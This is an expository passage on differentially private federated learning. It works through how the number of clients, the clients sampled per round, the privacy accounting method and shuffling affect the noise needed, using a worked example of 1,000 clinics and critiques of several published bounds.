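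The table shows five ways to split the same 500,000 records among clients. In every row, the server picks 10% of the clients per round, and each client replies 20 times.

| Clients (N) | Records per client (n) | Replies per round (K) | Per-client noise | Averaged noise | Trusted server's noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50,000 | 1 | 0.00086 | 0.00086 | 0.00086 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 10 | 0.0086 | 0.0027 | 0.00086 |
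| 1,000 | 500 | 100 | 0.086 | 0.0086 | 0.00086 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 1,000 | 0.86 | 0.027 | 0.00086 |
| 500,000 | 1 | 50,000 | 43 | 0.19 | 0.00086 |

The trusted server's noise doesn't depend on the number of clients, because every round uses 50,000 records. With ten clients, only one replies per round, so there is nothing to average and local protection adds no extra noise. With 500,000 clients, each patient is a client and trusts nobody, not even their own clinic. The averaged noise is then 22 times as large as with 1,000 clinics.

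Clinics can reduce the noise by pooling records within a group they already trust. If every ten clinics merged into one client, the averaged noise would fall by a factor of sqrt(10), but patients would have to trust whoever runs the group.

### The best any method can do

The size of the noise does not directly tell a designer how much worse the model will be. Lowy and Razaviyayn measure the harm as excess risk: how much higher the trained model's expected loss on new data is than the lowest loss that any choice of parameters could reach. They study convex losses, which are bowl-shaped, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. When all N clients reply in every round and their records come from the same distribution, the best achievable excess risk, leaving out constants and logarithms, is

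1 / sqrt(nN) + sqrt(d) / (epsilon × n × sqrt(N)).

The first term is the error from learning from a limited number of records, which would exist even without privacy protection. The second is the error added by record-level local DP.

The formula is both an upper and a lower bound. Lowy and Razaviyayn prove the upper bound by analysing a simple algorithm in which each client sends the average gradient of a random batch plus Gaussian noise. They also prove that no algorithm in a broad class can do better when epsilon is at most sqrt(N) and delta is small. The class includes every algorithm whose privacy analysis relies on the standard composition theorems. If only K clients reply per round, K replaces N in the upper bound, and Lowy and Razaviyayn leave open whether that is the best possible.

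The three quantities affect the privacy term differently:

- Doubling n, the records per client, halves it.
- Doubling N, the number of clients, cuts it by about 29%.
- Doubling d, the number of parameters, raises it by about 41%.

With a trusted server, the privacy term would be sqrt(d) / (epsilon × n × N), so doubling N would halve it too.

The proof of the lower bound shows where the lost factor of sqrt(N) comes from. Lowy and Razaviyayn take any locally private algorithm and consider a version that shuffles the clients' datasets before each round. They prove that the shuffled version satisfies central DP with an epsilon smaller by a factor of about sqrt(N), so the known lower bound for central DP applies with that smaller epsilon. Since all the records come from the same distribution, shuffling doesn't change the expected loss, and the bound also holds for the original algorithm.

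The privacy term is no larger than the sampling term when

d ≤ epsilon² × n,

again leaving out constants and logarithms. Lowy and Razaviyayn call this "privacy for free". N cancels out of the condition, because it reduces both terms at the same rate. Recruiting more clinics makes the model better but does not make privacy cheaper relative to the other error. Only more records per clinic, a larger epsilon or a smaller model can do that.

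For the clinics, epsilon² × n is 500, so privacy would add little error for a model with up to a few hundred parameters. Including the factor ln(1/delta) from the upper bound lowers the limit to about 43 parameters. A model with 10,000 parameters far exceeds both limits, and its privacy term is at least 4.5 times its sampling term. With a trusted server, the same comparison gives d ≤ epsilon² × nN, a limit of 500,000 parameters.

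### When clients' data differ

Clinics in different cities treat different patients, so the assumption of identical distributions rarely holds. For differing data and smooth losses, the algorithm of Lowy and Razaviyayn had a privacy term of

(sqrt(d) / (epsilon × n × sqrt(N)))^(4/5).

The quantity in brackets is normally below 1, so raising it to the power of 4/5 makes it larger. For a model with 10,000 parameters, if all 1,000 clinics replied in every round, it would rise from 0.0063 to 0.017. The error added by privacy would then be nearly three times the best bound for identical data.

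Gao, Lowy and colleagues (2024) removed this gap in *Private Heterogeneous Federated Learning Without a Trusted Server Revisited*. Their algorithm reaches the optimal rate for convex losses, including non-smooth ones, however much the clients' data differ. It runs in phases, eight of them when each client has 500 records. In each phase, the clients use a fresh batch about half the size of the last one and solve the training problem with an added penalty for moving away from the previous phase's answer. This penalty, which grows from phase to phase, keeps the solution from depending too heavily on any one record, even when the clients' data follow different distributions.

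The algorithm also needs fewer rounds. When the number of parameters is comparable to n, epsilon is around 1 and the loss is smooth, the number of rounds grows as (nN)^(1/4). The earlier algorithm, which reached the optimal rate only for identical data, needed a number of rounds proportional to nN. For the clinics' 500,000 records, (nN)^(1/4) is about 27 and nN is 500,000, before constants and logarithms.

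Neural networks have non-convex losses, for which the theory is less complete. *Private Non-Convex Federated Learning Without a Trusted Server* (Lowy, Ghafelebashi and Razaviyayn, 2023) measures progress by the squared length of the gradient, which is zero when training has reached a flat point. Its upper bound for record-level local DP is the same bracketed quantity raised to the power 4/3, and its lower bound is that quantity squared. As N grows, the upper bound falls as 1/N^(2/3), but the lower bound does not rule out an algorithm whose error falls as 1/N. If clients send their updates through a trusted shuffler, N replaces sqrt(N) inside the brackets. The gap between local and central noise therefore also appears in the upper bounds for non-convex training, though nobody has proved that it is unavoidable.

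### How much a client's records are worth

Excess risk measures how well a model predicts. Auddy, Peng and Paul (2026), in *Statistical Limits and Efficient Algorithms for Differentially Private Federated Learning*, instead study how accurately clients can estimate a model's true parameters, such as the effect of age on disease risk. They measure this accuracy by mean squared error, the average squared distance between the estimated and true parameters.

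In their private version of FedSGD, every client replies in all T rounds with its average gradient plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation

2C × sqrt(T) / (mu × n).

Here mu is the distance between the two bell curves in Gaussian differential privacy, and it equals 0.21 for the clinics. The formula is the square-root law with T replies per client and does not contain N.

For the same noise, the lemma gives each client a guarantee of mu against a server that sees every reply, and mu / sqrt(N) against an outsider who sees only the combined models. Changing one record moves the average over all clients by at most 2C/(nN), which is N times less than it moves its own client's reply. Averaging reduces the noise only by a factor of sqrt(N), so the record becomes sqrt(N) times harder to detect. With the clinics' 100 replies per round, the outsider's mu is 0.021. An outsider who starts at even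 odds about a record would guess correctly 50.4% of the time, compared with 54% for the server. The outsider's guarantee does not apply to someone who intercepts the uploads.

For clients of equal size, the mean squared error of this algorithm is at most of the order of

d / (nN) + T × d² / (mu² × n² × N).

This bound has the same form as Lowy and Razaviyayn's bound for strongly convex losses, which curve upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere. The d² appears because Auddy and colleagues let the clipping norm grow with sqrt(d). They note that the privacy term is N times larger than in the corresponding bound for a single pooled dataset. This factor of N is the square of the sqrt(N) gap because the bound is on squared error.

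Their lower bound expresses the cost as a loss of data. Up to constants, a client with n records contributes no more than

min(n, n² × mu² × ln(1/mu) / d)

unprotected records would. For a model with up to about 34 parameters, all 500 of a clinic's records count. For a model with 10,000 parameters, they are worth about two. Adding clinics adds these small contributions together, whereas doubling a clinic's records quadruples its contribution until it reaches n. The lower bound assumes that clients use fresh records in every round, while the algorithms reuse all of them, so the two results do not cover exactly the same methods.

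Federated Averaging's error bound also includes a term of d²/n², which does not depend on N, so adding clients does not reduce it. Each client trains on its own small dataset, so its model is slightly biased, and averaging does not remove the bias that the models share. For a model of fixed size and a weak privacy requirement, the bound is close to the best possible only while N is at most about n. The 1,000 clinics with 500 records each already exceed that limit. Auddy and colleagues reduce the bias with FedNewton, which follows one round of Federated Averaging with one step that uses the curvature of the loss, and can handle up to about n² clients. They also propose FedHybrid, which starts from an average of locally trained models and then continues with FedSGD.

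### What the simulations found

Auddy and colleagues tested both meanings of "more clients" on simulated data with known parameters, repeating each run 100 times. When new clients brought new records, the error of all four methods fell. When they split a fixed total of 20,000 records among more clients, the error of Federated Averaging rose sharply, while the error of the other three methods stayed relatively stable. According to the noise formula, the averaged noise in those three methods should also have risen, so their stable error suggests that the noise was small compared with other errors at those settings.

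The effect of splitting was clearer in their tests on neural networks. They divided the full training sets of MNIST (60,000 images) and CIFAR-10 (50,000 images) among 100 to 1,000 clients and used 10% of the clients per round. The accuracy of every method fell as the number of clients rose. By the noise formula, going from 100 to 1,000 clients raises the averaged noise by a factor of sqrt(10), as does splitting the clinics' records among 10,000 clients instead of 1,000. But all four methods added noise, so we can't tell how much of the loss in accuracy came from privacy and how much from each client training on fewer images. In a separate test with 100 clients, accuracy generally improved as the number of images per client rose from 50 to several hundred.

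A third simulation varied the number of training iterations, T. As T increased, the error first fell as the estimate approached the true value, then rose because the clients had to add more noise to every reply. With mu = 2, the error climbed well above that of non-private training after about 100 iterations, while with mu = 6 it stayed close to the non-private error for longer. Clients have to fix T before training starts because their noise depends on it.

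These budgets are much looser than the clinics'. At delta = 0.00001, a mu of 2 corresponds to an epsilon of about 10 and a mu of 6 to about 43. The clinics' mu of 0.21 requires almost ten times as much noise as a mu of 2, so their error would start rising after far fewer iterations.

### An early analysis that trusted the server

The 2019 paper *Federated Learning with Differential Privacy* was an early attempt to work out how N, K and T affect private training. In its algorithm, NbAFL ("noising before model aggregation"), each client trains a model, clips the trained parameters to length C, adds noise and uploads the result. The server averages the uploads, adds more noise if necessary and broadcasts the new model.

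NbAFL assumes an honest server and protects clients from eavesdroppers. It treats uploads as harder to intercept than broadcasts, because each client can switch channels between rounds. An eavesdropper sees at most L of a client's uploads but all T broadcasts. With c = sqrt(2 ln(1.25/delta)), the client adds noise of

c × L × 2C / (n × epsilon)

to protect its uploads. To protect the broadcasts, the averaged model needs noise of

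c × T × 2C / (n × N × epsilon).

The averaged client noise already supplies part of this. It is enough on its own if T is at most L × sqrt(N). If T is larger, the server adds noise with standard deviation

2cC × sqrt(T² − L²N) / (n × N × epsilon).

Suppose all 1,000 clinics replied in each of the 200 rounds. If an eavesdropper could intercept only one upload per clinic, each clinic would add noise of 0.019, which averaging would reduce to 0.0006. The broadcasts would need 0.0039, so the server would add almost all of it. If the eavesdropper could intercept seven or more uploads per clinic, the clinics' noise would be enough for the broadcasts.

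When L = T, the eavesdropper sees every upload, just as an untrusted server would. The condition for server noise becomes T > T × sqrt(N), which can't hold, so the server adds no noise. NbAFL then gives record-level local DP, and the averaged client noise is sqrt(N) times as large as the broadcasts require.

Extra clients reduce the noise more below the threshold N = (T/L)² than above it. Below it, the server adds noise, and the total noise in the broadcast model falls as 1/N. Above it, the clients' own noise dominates, and the total falls only as 1/sqrt(N). Both formulas grow linearly with the number of exposures, as in basic composition, so they give much more noise than necessary when L and T are large. With L = T = 200, each clinic would add noise of 3.9, compared with 0.27 under the square-root law.

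The paper reports that more clients improve convergence at a fixed privacy level. It also reports that there is a best number of rounds and that, when the server picks K of the N clients at random each round, some K between 0 and N works best. The paper tests these findings on MNIST with a small neural network, where the loss at epsilon = 60 was lower with 100 clients than with 50. It attributes the lower loss to both the larger total dataset and the smaller averaged noise, but the test does not separate the two effects.

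The tests used epsilons from 50 to 100 and a delta of 0.01. An epsilon of 50 lets an observer's odds grow by a factor of about 5 × 10^21, which is no protection in practice. The classical noise formula also fails at epsilon = 50, where it gives noise of 0.062 times the sensitivity for one intercepted upload, below Balle and Wang's floor of 0.1. The experiments can therefore illustrate how the quantities interact, but they give little evidence about accuracy under a meaningful privacy budget.

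The theory behind the findings is also in dispute. Talaei and Izadi (2024), in *Comments on "Federated Learning with Differential Privacy"*, argue that the main convergence bound is wrong because its proof uses an inequality in the wrong direction. The proof replaces the squared gradient length with a smaller quantity, which is a mistake only if the coefficient in front of it is positive. The bound shows training making progress when the coefficient is negative, and the step is valid in that case. Their corrected bound requires a coefficient that is not negative, so it never falls below the loss gap at the start of training and guarantees no progress.

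A more serious problem is that both versions of the bound multiply the variance per parameter by N, although the expected squared length of a noise vector is d times that variance. As a result, neither bound contains d, and their dependence on N is unreliable. Lowy and Razaviyayn separately object that the original bound rises and falls with the number of rounds and the paper does not say how many to use, so it is unclear what accuracy the method guarantees. The noise formulas do not depend on the convergence proof, so they still show when extra clients reduce the noise in proportion to N and when only in proportion to its square root.

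## Does sampling fewer clients per round reduce the noise?

With Gaussian noise, the noise in the average depends on the number of rounds and the total number of clients, but not on K, the number of clients sampled per round. If the server samples fewer clients, each client replies less often and can add less noise to each reply. But the server then has fewer replies to average, so less of the noise cancels, which exactly offsets the reduction.

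### Why K cancels

Suppose the server spreads participation evenly, so each client replies m = KT/N times. The square-root law then gives

per-client noise = sensitivity × sqrt(2 × (KT/N) × ln(1/delta)) / epsilon.

Averaging K replies divides this by sqrt(K):

averaged noise = sensitivity × sqrt(2 × (T/N) × ln(1/delta)) / epsilon.

The variance of the averaged noise is proportional to T/N and does not depend on K. For the clinics, T/N is 0.2, so the standard deviation is 0.004 × sqrt(2 × 0.2 × 11.5) / 1 ≈ 0.0086.

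| Clients per round (K) | Replies per client (m) | Per-client noise | Averaged noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0.027 | 0.0086 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.086 | 0.0086 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 0.27 | 0.0086 |

Each clinic's privacy budget limits the sum of 1/variance over all its replies to about 2,714. When the server averages replies with equal noise, their values of 1/variance add up. The 1,000 clinics can therefore supply about 2.7 million in total, or about 13,600 for each of the 200 rounds, which gives the averaged noise a standard deviation of 0.0086. K only determines whether a few clinics each use a lot of their budget in a round or many each use a little.

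The cancellation holds under the exact condition for Gaussian noise as well as under the leading-order formula. Both make per-client noise proportional to sqrt(m), and the exact condition gives averaged noise of 0.0067 for all three values of K.

It stops working when K is very small, because a client that takes part must reply at least once. With fewer than N/T = 5 clinics per round, some clinics never reply and their allowance goes unused. If the server picked one clinic per round, a different one each time, for 200 rounds, the noise in each round would be 0.019, more than twice 0.0086, because there would be no other replies to average it with.

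### When the noise does grow with K

K cancels because the per-client noise grows with the square root of the number of replies. Under basic composition, which applies when a client adds Laplace noise and wants a guarantee with delta = 0, the per-client noise grows in proportion to the number of replies, so the averaged noise grows with sqrt(K) and its variance with K. In this case, sampling fewer clients does reduce the noise. For a model with 10,000 parameters, the clinics' L1 sensitivity is up to 0.4, and the averaged Laplace noise is 0.36 with 10 clinics per round, 1.1 with 100 and 3.6 with 1,000.

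The averaged noise grows with K more because of the composition rule than because of the noise's distribution. If the clinics added Gaussian noise but tracked the privacy budget with basic composition, the averaged noise would be 0.013, 0.043 and 0.15 for the same three values of K. Sampling 10 clinics per round would then look almost 12 times better than sampling 1,000, although the two are equally good under a tighter accountant. Clients that accept a small delta can also use a tighter accountant for Laplace noise, which removes most of the extra noise from a large K when they reply many times.

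### The best K and T for each kind of noise

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Optimizing the Numbers of Queries and Replies in Federated Learning*, analysed both kinds of noise for FedSGD. They call each round a query from the server and each client's answer a reply. Their first proposition gives the expected squared length of the averaged Laplace noise. For clients with equal datasets and budgets, it is

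8 × eta² × d × K × T² × C₁² / (N² × n² × epsilon²),

where eta is the learning rate, which sets how far the model moves in each round, and C₁ is the limit on a gradient's L1 length. Their second proposition covers Gaussian noise:

c² × eta² × d × T × C² × ln(1/delta) / (N × n² × epsilon²),

where c is a constant that the paper does not specify. The Laplace expression is proportional to K × T² / N² and the Gaussian one to T/N, which agrees with the calculations for the clinics.

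They then bounded the expected squared distance between the trained and optimal parameters for smooth and strongly convex losses. The bound depends on the initial distance from the optimum, the differences between clients' data, the error from sampling only K clients per round, and the privacy noise. Running more rounds shrinks the first three contributions.

With Laplace noise, the fourth contribution eventually grows in proportion to K × T, so training for too long makes the bound worse. For a fixed T there is a best K, which rises with epsilon and the number of records and falls with T and with sqrt(d). If the designer can choose both K and T, the best K is either 1 or N. Zhou and colleagues conclude from their experiments that K = 1 is better in practice, because each client then replies as rarely as possible.

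With Gaussian noise, the noise contribution levels off as T grows, because the learning rate shrinks each round. The bound therefore approaches a floor that depends on the budget, the data and the model size, but not on K. The best choice is to use every client in every round, which reaches the floor fastest, and to run as many rounds as possible. For both kinds of noise, T = 0 can be best when the budget is so small that training would move the model away from a good answer.

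Zhou and colleagues tested these predictions with N = 10 clients. For MNIST, they trained a logistic regression model with 7,840 parameters and gave each client images of only two digits. For FEMNIST, which has 62 classes of handwritten letters and digits, they trained a small neural network with 110,526 parameters. They repeated each run ten times. The table gives the best number of rounds they calculated for Laplace noise.

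| Dataset | Clients per round (K) | Best T at epsilon = 1 | Best T at epsilon = 5 | Best T at epsilon = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 22 | 121 | 244 |
| MNIST | 5 | 5 | 32 | 67 |
| MNIST | 10 | 2 | 20 | 42 |
| FEMNIST | 1 | 11 | 70 | 145 |
| FEMNIST | 5 | 2 | 22 | 48 |
| FEMNIST | 10 | 1 | 14 | 31 |

At epsilon = 1, the best number of replies per client hardly depends on K, the number of clients per round. It is 2.2, 2.5 and 2 on MNIST for the three values of K, and about 1 on FEMNIST. Setting K = 1 spreads the same few replies over more rounds. At epsilon = 10, the best number of replies per client on MNIST rises from 24 with K = 1 to 42 with K = 10. With the number of rounds, T, fixed at 50 instead, the best K for epsilons of 1, 5 and 10 was 1, 3 and 5 on MNIST and 1, 2 and 3 on FEMNIST.

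The training runs matched the theory on the direction of each effect. With Laplace noise, a larger K gave a higher loss and lower accuracy, even with the best T for each K. On FEMNIST at epsilon = 1, 50 rounds gave a much higher loss than 10 or 11. With Gaussian noise and T = 100, a larger K gave a lower loss and higher accuracy, and K = 10 was best.

Zhou and colleagues also report that accuracy with Gaussian noise stayed very high at small budgets, but this result is less reliable. Each client used a random 1% of its records in each reply. The noise formula for such sampling holds only when epsilon is below some constant times q²m, where q is the share of records used and m is the number of replies. With at most 100 replies, q²m is at most 0.01, whereas the tested epsilons ran from 0.1 to 1. At epsilon = 1, if the unspecified constant c has its leading-order value, the noise was only about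 half the change that one record can make to a batch. With so little noise, keeping the batch secret adds little protection, so the real epsilon was probably larger than the stated one. The ranking of the K values probably still holds, because the shortfall in noise was largest for K = 1, which did worst anyway.

### What K still changes

If K does not affect the averaged Gaussian noise, the remaining reasons to choose one value over another are accuracy and cost. When a round includes few clients, the update reflects their data more than everyone's. Zhou and colleagues bound the expected squared distance between the sampled average gradient and the average over all clients by

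2 × (N − K)/(N − 1) × G²/K,

where G is the largest possible gradient length. Clipping sets G to 1 for the clinics, so the bound is 0.20 for K = 10, 0.018 for K = 100 and zero for K = 1,000.

These figures can be compared directly with the squared length of the averaged noise, which is 10,000 × 0.0086², or about 0.74, for a model with 10,000 parameters. Increasing the number of clinics per round from 10 to 100 therefore lowers the upper bound on the sum of the two from 0.93 to 0.76, and increasing it to 1,000 lowers the bound only to 0.74. For a model with 1,000 parameters, the squared length of the noise would be only 0.074, and the sampling error with 10 clinics per round could be almost three times as large.

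Noble, Bellet and Dieuleveut (2022), in *Differentially Private Federated Learning on Heterogeneous Data*, found a similar cost when clients take several local steps before replying. For Federated Averaging with noise added by the clients, their bound on the training loss contains a term proportional to

sqrt(1 − K/N) / sqrt(K × T),

which disappears only if every client replies in every round. The term is larger when the clients' data differ more. Their own algorithm, DP-SCAFFOLD, removes it. Each client keeps a noisy estimate of its own gradient, compares it with an estimate of the average over all clients, and uses the difference to correct every local step. A smaller cost of sampling remains in another term, which is proportional to 1 / ((K/N)^(2/3) × T). That term is about 5 times as large with 100 clinics per round as with all 1,000, and about 22 times as large with 10.

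Sampling more clients per round also requires more communication and computation. A model with 10,000 parameters takes up about 40 kilobytes at four bytes per parameter. Over 200 rounds, the clinics would upload 80 megabytes with K = 10, 800 megabytes with K = 100 and 8 gigabytes with K = 1,000. They would also compute 100 times as many gradients with K = 1,000 as with K = 10. Sampling 100 clinics per round makes this model nearly as accurate as using all 1,000, with a tenth of the communication and computation.

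### Three ways to count a client's replies

The cancellation assumes that each client plans for KT/N replies. A client could instead plan to reply in every round, or it could rely on amplification by sampling, which assumes that it participates with probability K/N and that the observer cannot tell whether it did. For Gaussian noise well above the sensitivity, this amplification multiplies the noise needed for T rounds by about K/N. The three methods give very different noise levels for the clinics when K = 100.

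| How the client counts | Per-client noise | Averaged noise | Averaged noise if K were four times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| It replies in all 200 rounds | 0.27 | 0.027 | Half |
| It replies at most KT/N = 20 times | 0.086 | 0.0086 | The same |
| It takes part with a 10% chance, unknown to the observer | 0.027 | 0.0027 | Double |

Each method needs sqrt(N/K), or about 3.2, times as much noise as the one below it. Counting every round favours sampling more clients, because the noise per client is the same for any K and a larger K cancels more of it. But amplification favours sampling fewer, because a client that rarely takes part is harder to detect.

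Setting the noise as if each clinic replies in every round is safe even if the server picks the same clinic 200 times, but a clinic that replies only 20 times leaves most of its privacy budget unused. A hard cap on the number of replies avoids this waste if the clinic enforces it. Privacy amplification by sampling needs the least noise, but it depends on the observer not knowing which clinics took part.

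This condition can hold under central DP, where a trusted server keeps the list of participants secret. Geyer, Klein and Nabi (2017) studied that setting in *Differentially Private Federated Learning: A Client Level Perspective*. They lowered the number of clients in a round and the noise together, keeping the ratio of noise variance to clients constant. In an early round this hardly changed the accuracy gained, but it reduced the privacy loss, so the server could run more rounds before it used up the privacy budget.

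Later results on random participation also apply to observers other than a server that knows which clients took part. *Privacy Amplification via Random Participation in Federated Learning* (2022) derives central DP guarantees for clients that decide at random whether to join and then sample their own records. In *Federated Learning with Enhanced Privacy via Model Splitting and Random Client Participation* (2025), lowering the chance of participating reduced the central privacy loss but left the local privacy level unchanged. *Federated f-Differential Privacy* (2021) proves privacy amplification against the other clients, because a client that sits out a round reveals nothing to them in that round.

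Amplification does not protect a clinic against a server that chose the participants, because the server knows which messages came from that clinic. If a clinic relied on amplification, added noise of 0.027 and replied 20 times, its epsilon against the server would be about 3.2 by the leading-order formula and 2.7 by the exact condition. At an epsilon of 2.7, the server's odds about a patient can grow by a factor of e^2.7, or about 15, instead of e^1, or about 2.7, at the intended epsilon of 1.

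### What an outsider and the server can learn

Noble and colleagues make this difference explicit. In DP-SCAFFOLD, each client adds Gaussian noise to its local gradients, so it never sends an exact update. The paper gives two guarantees for the same noise. One covers an outsider who sees the released models. The other covers a server that follows the protocol but studies every update it receives. If the outsider's guarantee has a given epsilon, the server's is larger by a factor of sqrt(M/l), where M is the number of clients and l the share picked per round. Written with N and K, the factor is

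N / sqrt(K).

For the clinics, noise that gives an epsilon of 1 against an outsider would give a weaker guarantee against the server, with an epsilon of 100 and a delta 5.5 times as large.

The factor of 100 is the product of two protections that the server's view removes:

- **Averaging.** An outsider sees only the average of K updates, in which a record is sqrt(K), or 10, times harder to detect than in its own client's update. The server sees each update before averaging.
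- **Sampling.** An outsider does not know whether a particular client took part in a round, which strengthens the guarantee by a factor of about N/K, also 10. The server picked the clients.

Noble and colleagues calculate the server's epsilon as if a client replied in all T rounds. Capping each client at KT/N replies would reduce that epsilon by a factor of sqrt(N/K), making it about sqrt(N), or 32, times the epsilon for an outsider who does not know the participants. If the clinics set their noise to give an epsilon of 1 against the server, the epsilon for that outsider would be roughly 0.03. For an outsider who does know the participants, it would be about 0.1.

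The way the client counts also explains a difference between earlier bounds. When the noise protects against the server and the client counts every round, the privacy term in the DP-SCAFFOLD bound is proportional to

sqrt(d) / (epsilon × n × sqrt(K)).

Lowy and Razaviyayn found the same dependence on K in their upper bound for training with K clients per round. If the client counts KT/N replies instead, N replaces K, and the term matches the best possible rate for training in which all N clients reply in every round. This second result is a calculation rather than a theorem, because the proof of the bound requires the server to draw clients independently in each round, and a cap interferes with some of those draws.

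The theorem holds for small epsilons, small batches and large noise. The paper's experiments report only the outsider's epsilon, which ranges from 7.2 to 13 in the main comparisons. Their privacy accounting also looks loose. In one test with an epsilon of 3 and a single local step, raising the noise scale from 10 to 160 increased the permitted number of rounds only from 542 to 546. Under the square-root law, 16 times as much noise would permit 256 times as many rounds, so a part of the calculation that does not depend on the noise must have dominated the result.

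### A formula that contains the sampling ratio

Wei, Li and colleagues (2020), in *User-Level Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*, propose an algorithm called UDP for protecting clients from a curious server. Despite its name, it provides record-level protection, since neighbouring datasets differ in one record. Each client adds noise with standard deviation

sensitivity × sqrt(2 × q × T × ln(1/delta)) / epsilon,

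where q = K/N. The sampling ratio makes this look like amplification, but q × T is just KT/N, so the formula is the square-root law for the average number of replies. With a learning rate of 1, it gives the clinics the same 0.086 as the cap. UDP adds noise to the updated parameters instead of the gradient, so other learning rates scale both the sensitivity and the noise.

The proof of this result treats each message as a mixture in which the client's record affected the message with probability q and had no effect with probability 1 − q. This mixture models an observer who cannot tell whether the client took part. For large noise, the resulting privacy loss is proportional to q², which would give the clinics noise of 0.027. But the proof expands the mixture into a sum and replaces a factor of l − 1 in the l-th term with its largest possible value. The l = 1 term should add nothing to the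 privacy loss, but after the replacement it adds an amount proportional to q, which dominates the total.

The resulting bound is looser than necessary for an outsider, but it happens to be the right size for a server that sees exactly KT/N replies from each client. The formula is therefore valid against the server only if no client replies more than KT/N times. The proof does not state this condition, and the algorithm does not enforce it.

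The noise term in the same paper's convergence analysis should be proportional to T/N, which does not depend on K. Wei and colleagues instead give a term proportional to KT/N, which misleadingly suggests that sampling fewer clients reduces the noise in the model. They use the noise variance of a single client where they should use the variance of the average, which is K times smaller. Like the bounds for NbAFL, the term also lacks a factor of d, so its size is unreliable even after this correction.

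### What happens to a client that replies more often than average

UDP picks K clients at random in each round and does not limit how often it picks the same one. With K = 100 and T = 200, about 44% of the 1,000 clinics would reply more than 20 times and exceed their budget. The clinic picked most often would probably reply about 35 times, which would raise its epsilon from 1 to about 1.3.

The problem gets worse as K falls, because the number of replies per client varies more relative to its average. With 10 clinics per round, each replies twice on average and adds noise of 0.027. About one clinic in 1,000 would reply eight times or more, and its epsilon would be at least 2. A small K therefore gives some clients less privacy than the average reply count would indicate, even though the averaged noise stays the same. The effect was probably small in the UDP experiments. With 30 of 50 clients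 in each of 200 rounds, the average was 120 replies and the busiest client would have had about 135, which raises epsilon by only 6%.

With Laplace noise and basic composition, a client's epsilon grows in direct proportion to the number of replies it sends. In the FEMNIST setting that Zhou and colleagues recommend for epsilon = 1, ten clients send 11 replies in total, so at least one client has to reply more than once. Each client's noise is set for the average of 1.1 replies, so a client that replies twice has an epsilon of about 1.8.

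Xu, Zhang and Huang (2026), in *JSAM*, set each client's noise from the total number of times the server selects it. They argue that the server must fix all the selection probabilities before training, because choosing clients in response to intermediate results would break the privacy guarantee. But fixing the probabilities is not enough, because the number of selections is still random and the client has to choose its noise before it knows that number. It is also unnecessary if each client limits its own replies, since the client then stays within its budget however the server chooses. L-RDP's per-client tracking makes such a limit easy to apply, and Behnia and colleagues warn that an accountant without it can both underestimate and overestimate the loss. For clinics with noise of 0.086, such an accountant would give an epsilon of 1 both for a clinic that replied 35 times and for one that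 replied 12 times, when the true values are about 1.3 and 0.8.

If the server keeps drawing clients independently, a hard cap means that it loses some replies. With a limit of 20, the clinics would turn down about 8% of the server's requests, mostly in the last rounds. The server would then average fewer than 100 replies in those rounds, so the results would be noisier. It can avoid this with an even schedule, for example by shuffling the clinics into ten groups of 100, calling on one group per round, and reshuffling after every ten rounds. Each clinic would then reply exactly 20 times. Some designs already plan participation in advance. *Low-Latency Federated Learning over Wireless Channels with Differential Privacy* (2021) assigns each client a participating ratio, which determines how many rounds it joins, and gives a larger ratio to clients whose data better represent the whole. Even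 with a schedule, each clinic has to count its own replies and refuse the 21st request, because it cannot rely on the server to stop asking.

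## How much does it help if the server cannot tell who sent which update?

A clinic adds noise of 0.086, however many other clinics take part, because the server reads each of its 20 messages and knows who sent them. The number of clients starts to matter if a third party shuffles the messages, a protocol reveals only their sum, nobody knows who took part, or there is no server. The other clients' messages and noise then partly hide each client's record, so each client needs less noise as more take part.

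The clinics gain most if the server sees only the sum of a round's 100 updates. Each clinic can then add noise of 0.0086 instead of 0.086, and the average is as accurate as with a trusted server. Shuffling whole updates does not help them, because the content of an update can give away its sender. All of these designs replace trust in the server with trust in something else, and a clinic that has reduced its noise has much weaker protection if that trust is misplaced.

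### Shuffling the messages

In the shuffle model, each client randomises its message, encrypts it so that only the server can read it, and sends it to a shuffler. The shuffler removes the senders' names and passes the round's messages to the server in random order. The server then cannot link a message to its sender, as long as it and the shuffler do not cooperate.

*Hiding Among the Clones* (Feldman, McMillan and Talwar, 2020) explains the gain as follows. Suppose the server wants to know whether a client's input was A or B. If every client's message satisfies local DP with an epsilon of epsilon₀ and a delta of zero, any message is at least e^(−epsilon₀) times as likely under one input as under another. Each of the other messages can therefore be treated, with probability e^(−epsilon₀), as a clone generated from A or B with equal chance. With 100 messages and epsilon₀ = 1, there are about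 36 clones. The server has to work out whether the client's message is among those generated from A or those generated from B, when both groups are random in size.

For K shuffled messages, this gives

epsilon = ln(1 + (e^epsilon₀ − 1)/(e^epsilon₀ + 1) × (8 × sqrt(e^epsilon₀ × ln(4/delta) / K) + 8 × e^epsilon₀ / K)),

provided that epsilon₀ is at most ln(K / (16 ln(2/delta))). At delta = 0.00001, no epsilon₀ meets this condition with fewer than 196 messages, so the formula gives nothing for 100. The condition comes from simplifying the mathematics. Comparing the two piles numerically gives a bound for any number of messages, and a much tighter one. The table shows both results for one round in which each message has a local epsilon of 1.

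| Messages shuffled | Largest epsilon₀ the formula allows | Epsilon from the formula | Epsilon from the numerical comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | None | No result | 0.55 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| 50,000 | 5.5 | 0.094 | 0.018 |

The numerical epsilon falls roughly as 1/sqrt(K). Losses from several rounds still add up by composition.

Feldman, McMillan and Talwar (2022), in *Stronger Privacy Amplification by Shuffling for Rényi and Approximate Differential Privacy*, counted more clones, which lowers the formula's result for 1,000 messages from 0.53 to 0.46. They later found an error in the proof. The tighter bound holds for some common procedures, including the coin-flip survey and its versions with more than two answers, but nobody knows whether it holds for every procedure. The 2020 theorem is the safe choice for the rest. *Decomposition-Based Optimal Bounds for Privacy Amplification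 via Shuffling* (2025) computes a separate bound for each procedure, and no method based on splitting up the message distributions can give a better one.

### Shuffling with Gaussian noise

The basic theorem requires local DP with a delta of zero, which Gaussian noise never satisfies. Feldman and colleagues extend the theorem to clients with a small local delta, but this adds about K times the local delta to the final delta. With 1,000 messages, each client would need a local delta of about 0.00000001, which raises its noise by about a quarter under the leading-order formula.

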